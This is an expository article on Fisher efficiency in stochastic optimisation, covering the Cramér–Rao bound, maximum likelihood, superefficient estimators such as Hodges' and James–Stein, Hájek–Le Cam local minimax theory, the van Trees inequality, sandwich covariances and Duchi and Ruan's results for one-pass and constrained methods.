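# Fisher efficiency in stochastic optimisation: when a training method matches the information bound

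## Fisher information, the Cramér–Rao bound and learning from a stream

A method for estimating unknown quantities from data is Fisher efficient if, as the data grow, its error shrinks to the smallest size that the information in the data allows. The British statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the idea in the 1920s for people who computed averages and standard deviations from a complete table of observations. Stochastic optimisation, the family of methods used to train most statistical models and neural networks, instead takes observations one at a time or in small groups, adjusts the model a little after each, and in many applications never returns to them. Such a method may waste information that a slower calculation on the stored data would have used, and Fisher efficiency is a way to measure that waste.

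### Estimators and the size of their errors

Suppose that k independent observations x₁, …, x_k come from a distribution with density p(x; θ*), which belongs to a known family p(x; θ). Here θ is a vector of d parameters and θ* is its true, unknown value. An estimator is any rule that turns the observations into a guess θ̂, which is random because the observations are. The estimator's bias is the average of θ̂ over repeated samples minus θ*, and an unbiased estimator has zero bias for every possible θ*. The estimator's covariance is the d × d matrix that describes how θ̂ scatters around its average, with the variances of the individual parameter estimates on the diagonal. For a single parameter, the mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so the mean squared error of an unbiased estimator equals its variance.

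Comparing covariance matrices, unlike comparing single variances, requires a choice of ordering. The usual rule is that A ≽ B when zᵀ(A − B)z ≥ 0 for every vector z. If A is the covariance of an estimator θ̂, then zᵀAz is the variance of zᵀθ̂, so an estimator with a smaller covariance estimates every linear combination of the parameters at least as precisely. Many pairs of matrices can't be ordered this way. For example, if one estimator has variances 1 and 4 for two parameters and another has 2 and 2, with no correlation in either case, neither covariance is below the other. It is therefore a little surprising that a single matrix lies below the covariance of every unbiased estimator.

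### Score and Fisher information

The likelihood of θ is the probability (or density) of the observed data, regarded as a function of θ. For independent observations it is a product of k factors, and its logarithm is a sum of k terms. The score is the gradient of one such term:

s(x; θ) = ∇ log p(x; θ).

A large score means that a small change in θ would make the observation noticeably more or less probable. The score averages to zero at the true parameter. Since ∇ log p = ∇p / p, its expectation under p is the integral of ∇p. This equals the gradient of the integral of p, which is zero because p integrates to 1 for every θ. The last step exchanges a derivative with an integral, and most of the regularity conditions in this theory are there to permit such exchanges.

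Fisher information is the covariance of the score at the true parameter:

F = E[s(x; θ*) s(x; θ*)ᵀ].

Covariances of independent terms add, so k independent observations carry information kF. de Lima (2025), in *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus*, works out two standard cases. For a Bernoulli variable, which equals 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, F = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 when θ is 0.01. For a Gaussian with unknown mean μ and unknown variance σ², F is diagonal, with entries 1/σ² for the mean and 1/(2σ⁴) for the variance, so less noise means more information about both parameters.

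### The Cramér–Rao bound

Harald Cramér and C. R. Rao independently published the bound that carries their names in the mid-1940s. Every unbiased estimator from k independent observations satisfies

Cov(θ̂) ≽ F⁻¹/k.

The proof for one parameter takes a few lines. The sum of the k scores, s_k, has mean zero and variance kF.

1. Unbiasedness means that E[θ̂] = θ for every θ. Differentiate both sides with respect to θ. The right side gives 1. On the left the derivative falls on the density, since the estimator itself is a function of the data alone, and the result is E[θ̂ s_k].
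2. Because s_k has mean zero, E[θ̂ s_k] is the covariance of θ̂ and s_k. That covariance is therefore exactly 1.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a squared covariance is at most the product of the two variances. So 1 ≤ Var(θ̂) · kF, which rearranges to Var(θ̂) ≥ 1/(kF).

Equality holds only if θ̂ − θ is a multiple of the total score. For several parameters, de Lima makes the same argument with a matrix form of Cauchy–Schwarz, which gives the inverse of the total score's covariance, (kF)⁻¹, as the lower bound.

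The first step of the proof assumes that the estimator is unbiased, and some biased estimators beat the bound. The proof also assumes that the likelihood is smooth. If the data are uniform between 0 and an unknown θ, the likelihood jumps at the largest observation and the Fisher information has no useful definition. The largest observation estimates θ with an error of order 1/k after k observations, which shrinks much faster than the usual 1/√k.

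Even for well-behaved models, an estimator rarely attains the bound exactly at a finite k. The sample variance of Gaussian data, with divisor k − 1, is unbiased and has variance 2σ⁴/(k − 1), while the bound is 2σ⁴/k. Its variance is 11 per cent above the bound with ten observations and 0.1 per cent above with a thousand. Training methods are called efficient in this asymptotic sense, meaning that the ratio of the variance to the bound tends to 1 as k grows.

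### Maximum likelihood and Fisher's idea of efficiency

The maximum likelihood estimator, the θ that makes the observed data most probable, approaches the Cramér–Rao bound in a wide class of models. Avetisyan, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science*, require, among other conditions, that different parameters produce different distributions, that θ* lies in the interior of the parameter space, that F is finite and invertible, and that the estimator converges to θ*. When the conditions hold, √k(θ̂ − θ*) converges in distribution to a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance F⁻¹.

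A one-parameter sketch shows where F⁻¹ comes from. At the maximum the scores sum to zero. Expanding that sum around θ* and solving for the error gives

√k(θ̂ − θ*) ≈ (k^(−1/2) · sum of the scores) / (−k⁻¹ · sum of the scores' derivatives).

The numerator tends to a Gaussian with variance F by the central limit theorem. The denominator tends to a constant by the law of large numbers, and that constant is also F, for a reason given below. The ratio therefore has variance F/F² = 1/F.

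de Lima reads off from this theorem that k times the variance of the estimator tends to F⁻¹. Strictly, that does not follow. As Vos (2026), in *On the Role of Fisher Information, Variance and Asymptotics in Statistical Inference*, stresses, convergence of a distribution does not imply convergence of its mean or variance, because rare and very large errors can dominate a variance while barely affecting the distribution. An extra condition, uniform integrability of the squared scaled errors, closes the gap. The distinction looks pedantic, but a coin-tossing example below turns on it.

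Fisher originally defined efficiency for large samples. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922), he described the object of statistical methods as "the reduction of data", meaning the replacement of many observations with a few quantities that hold as much of the relevant information as possible. Among estimators whose distribution becomes normal in large samples, he called those with the smallest possible standard deviation efficient. He also expressed efficiency as a percentage. If one method has twice the error of another on the same data, it needs four times as many observations to match it, so if the better method uses all the information available, the worse one uses a quarter of it and is 25 per cent efficient.

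One of Fisher's examples is estimating the standard deviation of normal data, either from the average absolute deviation, suitably rescaled, or from the root of the average squared deviation. Both converge to the right value, but the first method needs about 14 per cent more data for the same accuracy. Another example is estimating the centre of the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. Taking the sample mean doesn't help, because the mean of a hundred observations has the same distribution as a single observation. The median does converge to the centre, and its large-sample variance is π²/(4k) against a bound of 2/k, an efficiency of about 81 per cent.

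Fisher believed that maximum likelihood always extracts all the information in the data, but he admitted in print that he had no rigorous proof. *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood* (Stigler, 2007) describes how, by 1925, he had recast the theory around the limit of k times the variance and had an argument for its lower limit, two decades before Cramér and Rao. He split the variance of the total score into a part that the estimator accounts for and a remainder. For an estimator with variance V, the first part equals 1/V. It cannot exceed the total, kF, so 1/V ≤ kF. Later critics would not accept the argument because it treated the large-sample normal distribution as exact, but the same inequality is used today.

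### From likelihood to loss, and from batch to stream

Training replaces the likelihood with a loss ℓ(θ; x), which measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on observation x. The aim is to minimise the expected loss L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; x)], where the expectation is over the distribution that generates the data. From here on, θ* denotes the minimiser, which agrees with its earlier meaning when the loss is −log p(x; θ) (the log-likelihood loss, or log-loss). If the model is also correctly specified (it contains the true distribution), then L(θ) − L(θ*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, which is never negative and is zero at the true parameter.

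Nobody can compute L directly, since the distribution is unknown. The batch, or offline, approach stores all k observations, forms their average loss and minimises that average with as many passes over the data as the job takes. The result is the empirical risk minimiser, which for the log-likelihood loss is the maximum likelihood estimator. The one-pass, or online, approach handles each observation as it arrives and then discards it. Its basic method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which goes back to a 1951 paper by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro:

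θ_k = θ_{k−1} − η_k ∇ℓ(θ_{k−1}; x_k).

Here η_k is the step size, or learning rate. Because the observation x_k is independent of θ_{k−1}, its gradient at θ_{k−1} equals, on average, the gradient of the expected loss L at that point. One-pass SGD is therefore a noisy descent on L, the quantity we want to minimise, while a batch method descends on an estimate of L, the average loss over one sample.

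SGD needs much less memory and computation than finding the empirical minimum. It keeps d numbers in memory and, for a simple model, does work proportional to d for each observation. Frostig, Ge and colleagues (2014) note in *Competing with the Empirical Risk Minimizer in a Single Pass* that even the fast solvers for average losses must hold the whole sample in memory, and that the number of passes they need to get close enough to the empirical minimum grows with the logarithm of k.

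### Why three matrices coincide

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss L at its minimum θ*, and measures how sharply the loss curves upward there. The gradient noise covariance S is the covariance at θ* of the gradient from a single observation, and measures how much that gradient varies between observations. For a general loss, H and S need not be related.

For the log-likelihood loss of a correctly specified model, both equal the Fisher information. The case of S is immediate: the gradient of −log p is minus the score, and a sign change leaves the covariance alone, so S = F. For H, differentiate the log-density twice:

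∇² log p = (∇²p)/p − s sᵀ.

If we take expectations under p itself, the first term becomes the integral of ∇²p. This is the second derivative of the constant 1, so it is zero, leaving E[∇² log p] = −F. The loss is −log p, so H = F. This is also why the denominator in the maximum likelihood sketch tended to F.

The identity fails when the model is wrong. Suppose someone fits a Gaussian of assumed variance 1 to data whose variance is v. The log-likelihood loss is (x − θ)²/2 plus a constant, so its curvature H and the model's Fisher information F are both 1, but the gradient noise variance S is v. The sample mean minimises the average loss, and its variance is v/k, whereas F⁻¹/k would give 1/k. In general, the asymptotic covariance of the empirical risk minimiser is the sandwich H⁻¹SH⁻¹/k, which gives v/k here and reduces to F⁻¹/k when H = S = F.

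### A case where one pass loses nothing

Let the observations be Gaussian with unknown mean μ and known variance σ², and let the loss be the squared error (x − θ)². Its gradient is 2(θ − x). Avetisyan and colleagues run SGD on this problem with step size 1/(2k):

θ_k = θ_{k−1} − (1/(2k)) · 2(θ_{k−1} − x_k) = (1 − 1/k) θ_{k−1} + x_k/k.

At k = 1 the starting point gets weight zero, so θ₁ = x₁. At k = 2 the estimate is the average of x₁ and x₂, and in general θ_k is the sample mean of the first k observations. The sample mean is unbiased with variance σ²/k. The Fisher information of one observation is 1/σ², so the Cramér–Rao bound for k observations is also σ²/k. SGD therefore meets the bound at every k, not just asymptotically, while storing only one number and a counter.

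This result depends on the step size. The squared loss has curvature H = 2, so the step 1/(2k) is H⁻¹/k. The log-likelihood loss has curvature 1/σ², so the same updates would need the step σ²/k, which is again the inverse curvature divided by k. In this example the curvature is a single number, known in advance and the same at every θ.

### From parameter error to excess loss

People who train models usually care less about the parameters than about the loss. The excess loss L(θ̂) − L(θ*) follows from the parameter error by a second-order expansion. The gradient of L vanishes at the minimum, so near θ*

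L(θ̂) − L(θ*) ≈ ½ (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ*).

If the bias is negligible, the expectation of the right side is ½ tr(H · Cov(θ̂)), where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Insert the sandwich covariance and the excess loss of the empirical risk minimiser comes to ½ tr(H⁻¹S)/k, the benchmark that Frostig and colleagues set for one-pass methods. For a correctly specified log-likelihood S equals H, the product H⁻¹S is the identity matrix, its trace is d, and the excess loss is

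d/(2k).

At the bound, the Fisher information cancels out of the expected excess loss. Errors are larger in directions of parameter space that the data determine poorly, but they affect the predictions less. Each parameter therefore adds 1/(2k) to the expected log-loss after k observations, whatever its role in the model. A model with a thousand parameters and a million observations would have an expected excess loss of 0.0005 nats.

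This conversion depends on the quadratic approximation, which can fail badly for a Bernoulli variable. Let θ* be the small probability of a 1. The maximum likelihood estimate is the fraction of 1s in the sample. It is unbiased, and its variance θ*(1 − θ*)/k equals F⁻¹/k exactly, so in parameter error it meets the bound at every k, as the Gaussian mean did. But with probability (1 − θ*)^k the sample contains only zeros, and the estimate is 0. The fitted model then assigns probability zero to a 1, so the log-loss is infinite when a 1 eventually occurs. Avetisyan and colleagues use this example to warn against trusting asymptotic theory in small samples.

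For θ* = 0.01, the all-zero sample has a probability of about 37 per cent at k = 100 and about 1 in 23,000 at k = 1,000. Because this probability is positive at every k, the expected excess loss of the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite at every k, although in most samples of a few thousand observations the excess loss is of the order of 1/(2k). This is the gap Vos describes between a limiting distribution and its moments, in a problem with one parameter and two outcomes. Starting the count with one imaginary 1 and one imaginary 0 fixes the problem by keeping the estimate away from the boundary. This adds a bias of order 1/k, which is negligible beside the random error of order 1/√k.

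### The question for one-pass methods

The Gaussian mean is unusually easy to estimate from a stream because the sample mean contains all the information in the data about μ, so the observations can be discarded. In logistic regression, the standard model for a yes-or-no outcome, the curvature depends on the unknown parameters, and in general no summary of fixed size determines the maximum likelihood estimate. A one-pass method takes its early steps from a poor θ, with a poor estimate of the curvature, and cannot go back to the observations to correct those steps. It keeps only its current parameters and possibly a running average of past ones or a d × d matrix, such as the estimate of F that natural gradient descent uses.

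The question is whether a method that uses each observation once and keeps only a small state can do as well, constant included, as one that keeps all the data. Frostig and colleagues divide the expected excess loss of the empirical risk minimiser by that of the one-pass method, and they ask for this ratio to tend to 1 on every problem in a broad class. This is a stronger requirement than an excess loss that falls in proportion to 1/k. If the one-pass method's constant is four times too large, the ratio is one quarter, and the method in effect wastes three observations in four, as in Fisher's 25 per cent example.

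## What the lower bound rules out

The Cramér–Rao bound covers only unbiased estimators, and SGD is almost never unbiased. Its starting point biases every later iterate. Where the gradient is a nonlinear function of θ, it adds further bias, because the average gradient over a scatter of parameter values differs from the gradient at their average. Neither bias arose in estimating the Gaussian mean, because the gradient of the loss is linear and the first step was exactly long enough to erase the starting point. For most other problems, calling a method efficient requires a bound that also covers biased estimators.

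### How bias gets around the bound

A small change to the Gaussian example shows the difficulty. Take observations with mean θ* and variance σ², the loss (x − θ)²/2, and the step size 1/(j + k₀) at observation j. The positive offset k₀ keeps the early steps small, a common precaution. After k observations, SGD has reached

θ_k = (k₀θ₀ + x₁ + … + x_k)/(k + k₀),

as if k₀ imaginary observations, all equal to the starting point θ₀, had come first. The variance is kσ²/(k + k₀)², which is below σ²/k whatever the value of θ*. The squared bias adds k₀²(θ₀ − θ*)²/(k + k₀)², and the total still falls below σ²/k whenever θ₀ lies within σ√(2/k₀ + 1/k) of θ*. With σ = 1, k₀ = 10 and a thousand observations, that distance is about 0.45. So quite ordinary SGD beats the Cramér–Rao bound if it happens to start close enough to the answer.

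Gassiat and Stoltz (2024), in *The van Trees inequality in the spirit of Hájek and Le Cam*, derive a version of the bound for biased estimators under very weak conditions. If an estimator's bias at θ is b(θ), its variance is at least (1 + b′(θ))²/(kF). SGD with an offset meets this bound exactly, because 1 + b′ = k/(k + k₀). But the formula is of little use as a benchmark, because the bound depends on each estimator's own bias. For example, a rule that ignores the data and always returns 0.7 has b′ = −1, and its lower bound and variance are both zero.

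In the SGD example, the advantage fades with more data, because k times the mean squared error tends to σ² for every θ* and every θ₀. This doesn't happen for every estimator. In 1951 the American statistician Joseph Hodges found one that beats F⁻¹ at some θ* even in the limit. Fisher had believed, roughly, that no estimator could do this.

### Hodges' estimator

Let the k observations be Gaussian with unknown mean θ* and variance 1, and let X̄ be their sample mean. Hodges' estimator equals X̄ if |X̄| is larger than k^(−1/4), and 0 otherwise. As k grows, the threshold shrinks more slowly than the standard error 1/√k.

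If θ* is 0, the magnitude of the sample mean falls below the threshold with probability tending to 1. The estimator then returns exactly 0, and k times its mean squared error tends to 0. If θ* is not 0, the threshold eventually drops far below |θ*|, the estimator coincides with the sample mean, and k times its mean squared error tends to 1, the Cramér–Rao value. In the limit, the estimator is therefore as good as the sample mean at every nonzero θ* and infinitely better at 0, where statisticians call it superefficient.

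The estimator can have a much larger error than the sample mean when θ* is close to zero. With k = 10,000, the standard error is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.1. If θ* is 0.05, X̄ passes the threshold only if it is at least five standard errors too high, so the estimate is 0 in all but about three samples in ten million. The squared error is then 0.0025, which is 25 times the variance of the sample mean. At the worst value of θ*, near 0.09, the ratio is about 69. The ratio at half the threshold is √k/4, so it grows with more data and reaches 250 for a million observations. The values of θ* with these large errors move towards zero as k grows, so a limit taken at any fixed θ* misses them.

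Methods used in practice share this defect. Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, study estimators that set truly zero coefficients to exactly zero with probability tending to 1. They prove that the worst-case risk of any such estimator tends to the largest value the loss can take, which is infinity for squared error. In their simulations of one popular penalty, tuned for sparsity, worst-case performance relative to maximum likelihood worsened as the sample grew.

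### The James–Stein estimator

Hodges' estimator gains at one point and loses badly around it. In three or more dimensions it is possible to gain at every point, at least in total squared error. Charles Stein proved this in 1956, and he and Willard James published an explicit estimator in 1961. Let the observations be Gaussian vectors with mean θ* and identity covariance, so that the sample mean X̄ has total mean squared error d/k. The James–Stein estimator shrinks it towards the origin:

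θ̂ = (1 − (d − 2)/(k‖X̄‖²)) X̄.

To find its error, rescale to Y = √k X̄, which has mean μ = √k θ* and identity covariance. The estimator becomes Y − (d − 2)Y/‖Y‖². Expanding the squared distance from μ leaves a cross term, the expectation of (Y − μ)ᵀY/‖Y‖². For a Gaussian, integration by parts turns this into the expected divergence of Y/‖Y‖², and that divergence is (d − 2)/‖Y‖². Collecting terms,

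k · E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² = d − (d − 2)² E[1/‖Y‖²].

The correction is negative for every θ* when d is at least 3. In ten dimensions, the right side is 2 when θ* is at the origin and about 9.4 when θ* is ten standard errors away, compared with 10 for the sample mean.

James–Stein reduces the total squared error but may increase the error in a single coordinate, such as one large mean among many zeros. Its error matrix therefore need not lie below F⁻¹/k in the matrix ordering. For fixed d and θ* ≠ 0, its advantage also vanishes as k grows, since ‖Y‖² grows in proportion to k. How soon this happens depends on d. If θ* has length 1 and a thousand coordinates, shrinkage halves the total error at k = 1,000 and reduces it by 9 per cent at k = 10,000. An asymptotic theory with d fixed treats these effects as transient, which is reasonable for a model with ten parameters but much less so for one with more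 parameters than observations.

### Regular estimators and the convolution theorem

Both counterexamples depend on a special point and behave differently when the true parameter moves slightly away from it. The Czech statistician Jaroslav Hájek turned this into a condition. Suppose that with k observations the true parameter is θ* + h/√k, for some fixed vector h. Shifts of this size matter because k observations can only just detect them. An estimator is regular at θ* if √k times its error has the same limiting distribution for every h.

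Hodges' estimator isn't regular at zero. When the truth is h/√k, it returns 0 with a probability tending to 1, so √k times its error tends to −h, which depends on h. The James–Stein estimator isn't regular at the origin either, because the amount of shrinkage there depends on h. The rule that always returns 0.7 isn't regular at 0.7. SGD with an offset is regular everywhere, because its bias is of order 1/k and still tends to zero when multiplied by √k. Regularity therefore excludes guesses that happen to be right but allows the kind of bias that training methods usually have.

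Hájek's convolution theorem of 1970 gives the limiting distribution of √k(θ̂ − θ) for every regular estimator in a smooth model. It is the distribution of a sum Z + W, where Z is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance F⁻¹, and W is independent of Z. If W has a covariance, the limiting covariance is F⁻¹ plus the covariance of W, so it cannot lie below F⁻¹. An estimator is efficient when W is zero, and an inefficient regular estimator behaves like an efficient one plus independent noise. For example, the median of Gaussian data has a variance of about πσ²/(2k), and in large samples it equals the sample mean plus independent noise of variance (π/2 − 1)σ²/k.

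The reason is local asymptotic normality, a property named by Lucien Le Cam, the other founder of this theory. For large k, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between θ* + h/√k and θ* is close to hᵀΔ − ½hᵀFh, where Δ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance F under θ*. A single Gaussian observation with mean h and covariance F⁻¹ would give the same expression, so asymptotically the whole sample is as informative about h as that one observation. A regular estimator corresponds to a rule for estimating h from the observation whose error has the same distribution for every h. The only such rules return the observation itself, with or without extra noise.

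### The local asymptotic minimax theorem

Regularity is a restriction on estimators, and someone might reasonably ask what happens without it. The local asymptotic minimax theorem, due to Hájek and Le Cam in 1972, drops the restriction and instead judges each estimator by its worst performance in a small neighbourhood. For any sequence of estimators and any vector z,

lim_{c→∞} lim inf_{k→∞} sup_{‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ c/√k} k · E_θ[(zᵀ(θ̂ − θ))²] ≥ zᵀF⁻¹z.

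The order of the limits matters. First k grows with c fixed, which shrinks the neighbourhood to θ*, and then c grows. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla (2024), in *Generalized van Trees inequality*, stress that the supremum over the neighbourhood cannot be removed, because it eliminates superefficient estimators. Hodges' estimator returns 0 throughout such a neighbourhood of zero once k is large, so its worst scaled error is c², which grows without limit. The James–Stein estimator only loses its advantage, because its scaled error approaches d as the distance from the origin grows.

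Because the bound is local, it also avoids the opposite mistake of judging a method by the hardest possible problem. For a coin with unknown probability θ, the variance of the best estimate from k flips is about θ(1 − θ)/k, and its worst case over all coins is 0.25/k. For a coin with θ* = 0.01, the local theorem sets a much stricter standard of 0.0099/k.

The theorem requires the model's square-root density to change smoothly with θ in an average sense. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla note that the double-exponential density, ½exp(−|x − θ|), meets this condition despite its sharp peak and has a well-defined Fisher information. The uniform distribution between 0 and θ does not meet it, as in the previous section. F must also be invertible. Gassiat and Stoltz note that if F is singular, the lower bound is infinite in the directions that F maps to zero, so no estimator can achieve a 1/√k error uniformly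 in those directions.

### The van Trees inequality

The usual proofs of these theorems require a good deal of machinery. A shorter route goes through an inequality from Harry van Trees's 1968 textbook on detection and estimation, which holds for every estimator at every k and needs no unbiasedness. It bounds the average error over a range of parameters instead of the error at one. For a single parameter, choose a weight function q(θ) that integrates to 1 and vanishes at the ends of an interval. Then

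∫ E_θ[(θ̂ − θ)²] q(θ) dθ ≥ 1/(kF̄ + I_q),

where F̄ is the average of the Fisher information under q, and I_q = ∫ q′(θ)²/q(θ) dθ measures how concentrated q is.

The proof resembles the one for Cramér–Rao. It treats θ as random with density q and uses r(x, θ), the joint density of the parameter and all k observations. The average of (θ̂ − θ) times the derivative of log r with respect to θ is the integral of (θ̂ − θ) ∂r/∂θ, which can be integrated by parts over θ with the data held fixed. The boundary terms vanish because q vanishes at the boundary. Since θ̂ depends only on the data, the derivative of θ̂ − θ is −1, and the result is exactly 1. Averaging over θ gives this value without the unbiasedness that the Cramér–Rao proof needs. The mean square of the derivative of log r is kF̄ + I_q, so the bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Gassiat and Stoltz show that this bound is the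 Cramér–Rao bound itself, applied to a model that shifts the weight function and the parameter together.

The local minimax theorem for squared error now follows. Rescaling q to the interval θ* ± c/√k makes I_q equal to (k/c²)I₁, where I₁ is its value on the interval from −1 to 1. The worst error in the interval is at least the average, so the worst value of k times the mean squared error is at least 1/(F̄ + I₁/c²). As k grows, F̄ tends to F, and as c then grows, the bound tends to 1/F.

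The inequality also gives numerical bounds at finite k. The weight cos²(πu/2) on the interval from −1 to 1 has I₁ = π². For a Gaussian mean with variance 1, no estimator can therefore keep k times its mean squared error below 1/(1 + π²/100) ≈ 0.91 throughout an interval of ten standard errors on either side of a point. With three standard errors on either side, the bound is only 0.48, which leaves room for a method with good prior information. The bound applies to SGD, whatever its bias, momentum or step-size schedule, because its output is a function of the data and perhaps some random numbers of its own.

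### When the model is wrong: the sandwich covariance

The discussion so far has assumed that the data came from the model. Most training losses are at best the log-likelihood of a model that nobody believes is literally true. The previous section gave the sandwich formula H⁻¹SH⁻¹/k for such cases without deriving it.

Let θ̂ minimise the average loss over k observations, and suppose that θ̂ converges to θ*, the minimiser of the expected loss. The average gradient is zero at θ̂. Expand it around θ*:

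0 ≈ g_k + H_k(θ̂ − θ*).

Here g_k is the average of ∇ℓ(θ*; x_i) over the sample, and H_k is the average of the second derivatives at θ*. Each term of g_k has mean zero, because θ* minimises the expected loss, and covariance S. As in the sketch for maximum likelihood, √k g_k tends to a Gaussian, here with covariance S, and H_k tends to H. Solving for the error,

√k(θ̂ − θ*) ≈ −H⁻¹ √k g_k,

which tends to a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹SH⁻¹. The argument needs an invertible H, a minimum in the interior of the parameter space, and second derivatives that do not change abruptly near θ*. It nowhere assumes that the data come from a particular family.

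Duchi and Ruan (2016), in *Asymptotic Optimality in Stochastic Optimization*, observe that any parameter whose average loss is within o(1/k) of the minimum, a gap that vanishes faster than 1/k, has the same limiting distribution as the exact minimiser. The average of the SGD iterates also has the same limiting covariance, and the proof is in a later section.

In the following regression example, the sandwich variance is three times the value given by the model's own formula. Let x be standard Gaussian and y = θ*x + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and variance x², so larger inputs tend to have larger errors. Suppose we fit θ with the squared loss (y − θx)²/2, which is the log-likelihood loss of a model with constant noise variance 1. The curvature is H = E[x²] = 1, and the model's Fisher information F is also 1. The gradient noise is S = E[x²ε²] = E[x⁴] = 3. The true asymptotic variance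 is therefore 3/k, while the model's formula gives 1/k. The natural gradient preconditions with F, which need not match H or S when the model is wrong.

### The loss sets the ceiling

In that regression example, there is a better estimator than least squares. If ε is Gaussian given x, the ratio y/x has mean θ* and variance 1, so the average of the k ratios has variance 1/k, which is the Fisher bound for the true distribution. Even an exact minimiser of the squared loss has variance 3/k, so least squares is one third efficient, and a better optimiser cannot change that.

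The classic case is absolute error. Let the data be Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², and let the loss be |x − θ|. The gradient from one observation is +1 or −1, depending on whether x is below or above θ, so S = 1. The expected gradient at θ is 2Φ((θ − μ)/σ) − 1, where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function. Its slope at θ = μ is H = 2/(σ√(2π)). The sandwich is then

H⁻¹SH⁻¹ = πσ²/2.

The Fisher bound is σ², so absolute error reaches 2/π, or about 64 per cent, of full efficiency, and needs 57 per cent more data than the sample mean for the same accuracy. (The loss has a kink, so its second derivative cannot be averaged over observations, but the expected loss is smooth and an expansion of the expected loss works.)

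The ceiling is even firmer for a one-pass method. For each observation x, the method receives only the sign of x minus the current θ. This sign carries Fisher information 2/(πσ²) about μ when θ equals μ, and less elsewhere, such as 0.44/σ² when θ is one standard deviation away. So k signs carry at most 2k/(πσ²) in total, however the method chooses θ at each step. By the van Trees inequality, no rule that uses only these gradients can exceed 64 per cent efficiency in the local minimax sense, even if it doesn't use the signs to minimise the loss.

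Whether a loss wastes information depends on the data distribution. For the double-exponential distribution, absolute error is the log-likelihood loss and is fully efficient. Squared error is only 50 per cent efficient, because the distribution has variance 2 and Fisher information 1. An optimiser is therefore Fisher efficient only for a particular pairing of loss and data distribution, and for any other pairing the best it can achieve is the sandwich covariance.

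### Lower bounds when the distribution is unknown

The sample mean beats the minimiser of absolute error on Gaussian data, so the sandwich is not a limit when the data are known to be Gaussian. Duchi and Ruan establish the sense in which it is a limit by changing the neighbourhood used in the local minimax theorem. That theorem varies θ within a known family of distributions. In stochastic optimisation the loss is known but the distribution P of the data is not, so they vary P itself and ask for the minimiser of the expected loss under whichever distribution generated the data.

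The neighbourhood consists of tilted distributions, which reweight each outcome x by a factor close to 1 + uᵀg(x). Here g is a function with mean zero, such as the gradient noise ∇ℓ(θ*; x), and u is a vector of length at most c/√k. The bound comes from comparing how far a tilt moves the minimiser with how easily k observations can detect the tilt.

1. Tilting adds approximately uᵀS(θ − θ*) to the expected loss. The minimiser moves to θ* − H⁻¹Su.
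2. The score with respect to u, at u = 0, is g(x), so the Fisher information about u is S. From k observations no estimator can locate u, in the local minimax sense, with covariance below S⁻¹/k.
3. The minimiser is a linear function of u with matrix −H⁻¹S. Its covariance is therefore at least (H⁻¹S)S⁻¹(SH⁻¹)/k = H⁻¹SH⁻¹/k.

No other choice of g gives a larger bound, so the problem is hardest in the direction of the gradient noise. Duchi and Ruan prove the result for every symmetric error measure whose sublevel sets are convex. They also show that one may replace the tilts with all distributions within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of c/k from P. Superefficiency is possible only for a set of u with volume zero.

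This resolves the Gaussian median puzzle. If tilts must keep the data Gaussian, the mean and median move together and the bound is σ². Without that restriction, the hardest tilt moves weight from one side of the median to the other regardless of distance. This shifts the median and the mean by different amounts, so the sample mean no longer estimates the median, and the bound for the median rises to πσ²/2. The sandwich is therefore the right standard for someone who trusts the loss and knows nothing else about the distribution. Using the Fisher bound also requires trusting a model.

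### Constraints

Many problems confine θ to a set, such as non-negative weights or a ball of limited radius. Suppose the minimiser lies on the boundary and the expected loss would fall at a nonzero rate if θ could cross it. Small changes in the data then move the minimiser along the boundary but not off it. To leading order, the error is zero in directions that leave the boundary, so the constraint makes estimation easier.

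Write the constraints as fᵢ(θ) ≤ 0, and call those with fᵢ(θ*) = 0 active. Let P_T be the projection onto the directions tangent to all active constraints. Let H_c be the Hessian of the expected loss plus the Hessians of the active constraints, each multiplied by its Lagrange multiplier λᵢ, the strength with which that constraint pushes back. The optimal covariance per observation is

(P_T H_c P_T)† S (P_T H_c P_T)†,

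where † inverts the matrix on the tangent directions and leaves zero elsewhere. Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang (2023), in *Asymptotic normality and optimality in nonsmooth stochastic approximation*, give the formula in this form. Duchi and Ruan write P_T H_c† P_T for the inverted matrix, which agrees only if H_c maps tangent directions to tangent directions.

The minimiser of the average loss reaches this covariance. For some years it was unclear whether one-pass methods could too. Projected SGD takes a normal step and then moves to the nearest point of the allowed set, and it never settles on the boundary. Duchi and Ruan illustrate this with the loss θ on the interval from −1 to 1 and standard Gaussian gradient noise. About one gradient in six has the wrong sign and moves the iterate off the optimal point −1. They therefore used dual averaging, a method of Yurii Nesterov that computes each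 iterate from the sum of all past gradients. Eventually this sum pushes the iterate firmly against the boundary. In all of a thousand simulated runs of a small regression problem, their version lay on the right constraint by the fortieth step.

Duchi and Ruan prove that their variant of Nesterov's dual averaging, which gives later gradients less weight, is optimal under linear constraints when its iterates are averaged. Once the iterates stay on a flat face, the method is ordinary SGD within that face. On a curved boundary, the averaged iterates can be suboptimal. Duchi and Ruan show this by minimising the expectation of −(e₁ + s)ᵀθ over the unit ball, where e₁ is the first coordinate vector and s is standard Gaussian noise. The optimal covariance is I − e₁e₁ᵀ, and averaging the iterates of Nesterov's original method gives twice that, or 50 per cent efficiency. Each late iterate is the sum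 of the vectors e₁ + s seen so far, rescaled to length 1, which is already the empirical risk minimiser for those observations. Averaging mixes these with less accurate early iterates and doubles the variance, so the last iterate is the better estimate in this example. Duchi and Ruan's variant does not even achieve the 1/√k rate here.

They remarked that SGD is also suboptimal on this problem, and built a more elaborate method that alternates dual averaging with steps along the curved surface. They describe the method as "perhaps of more intellectual than practical interest".

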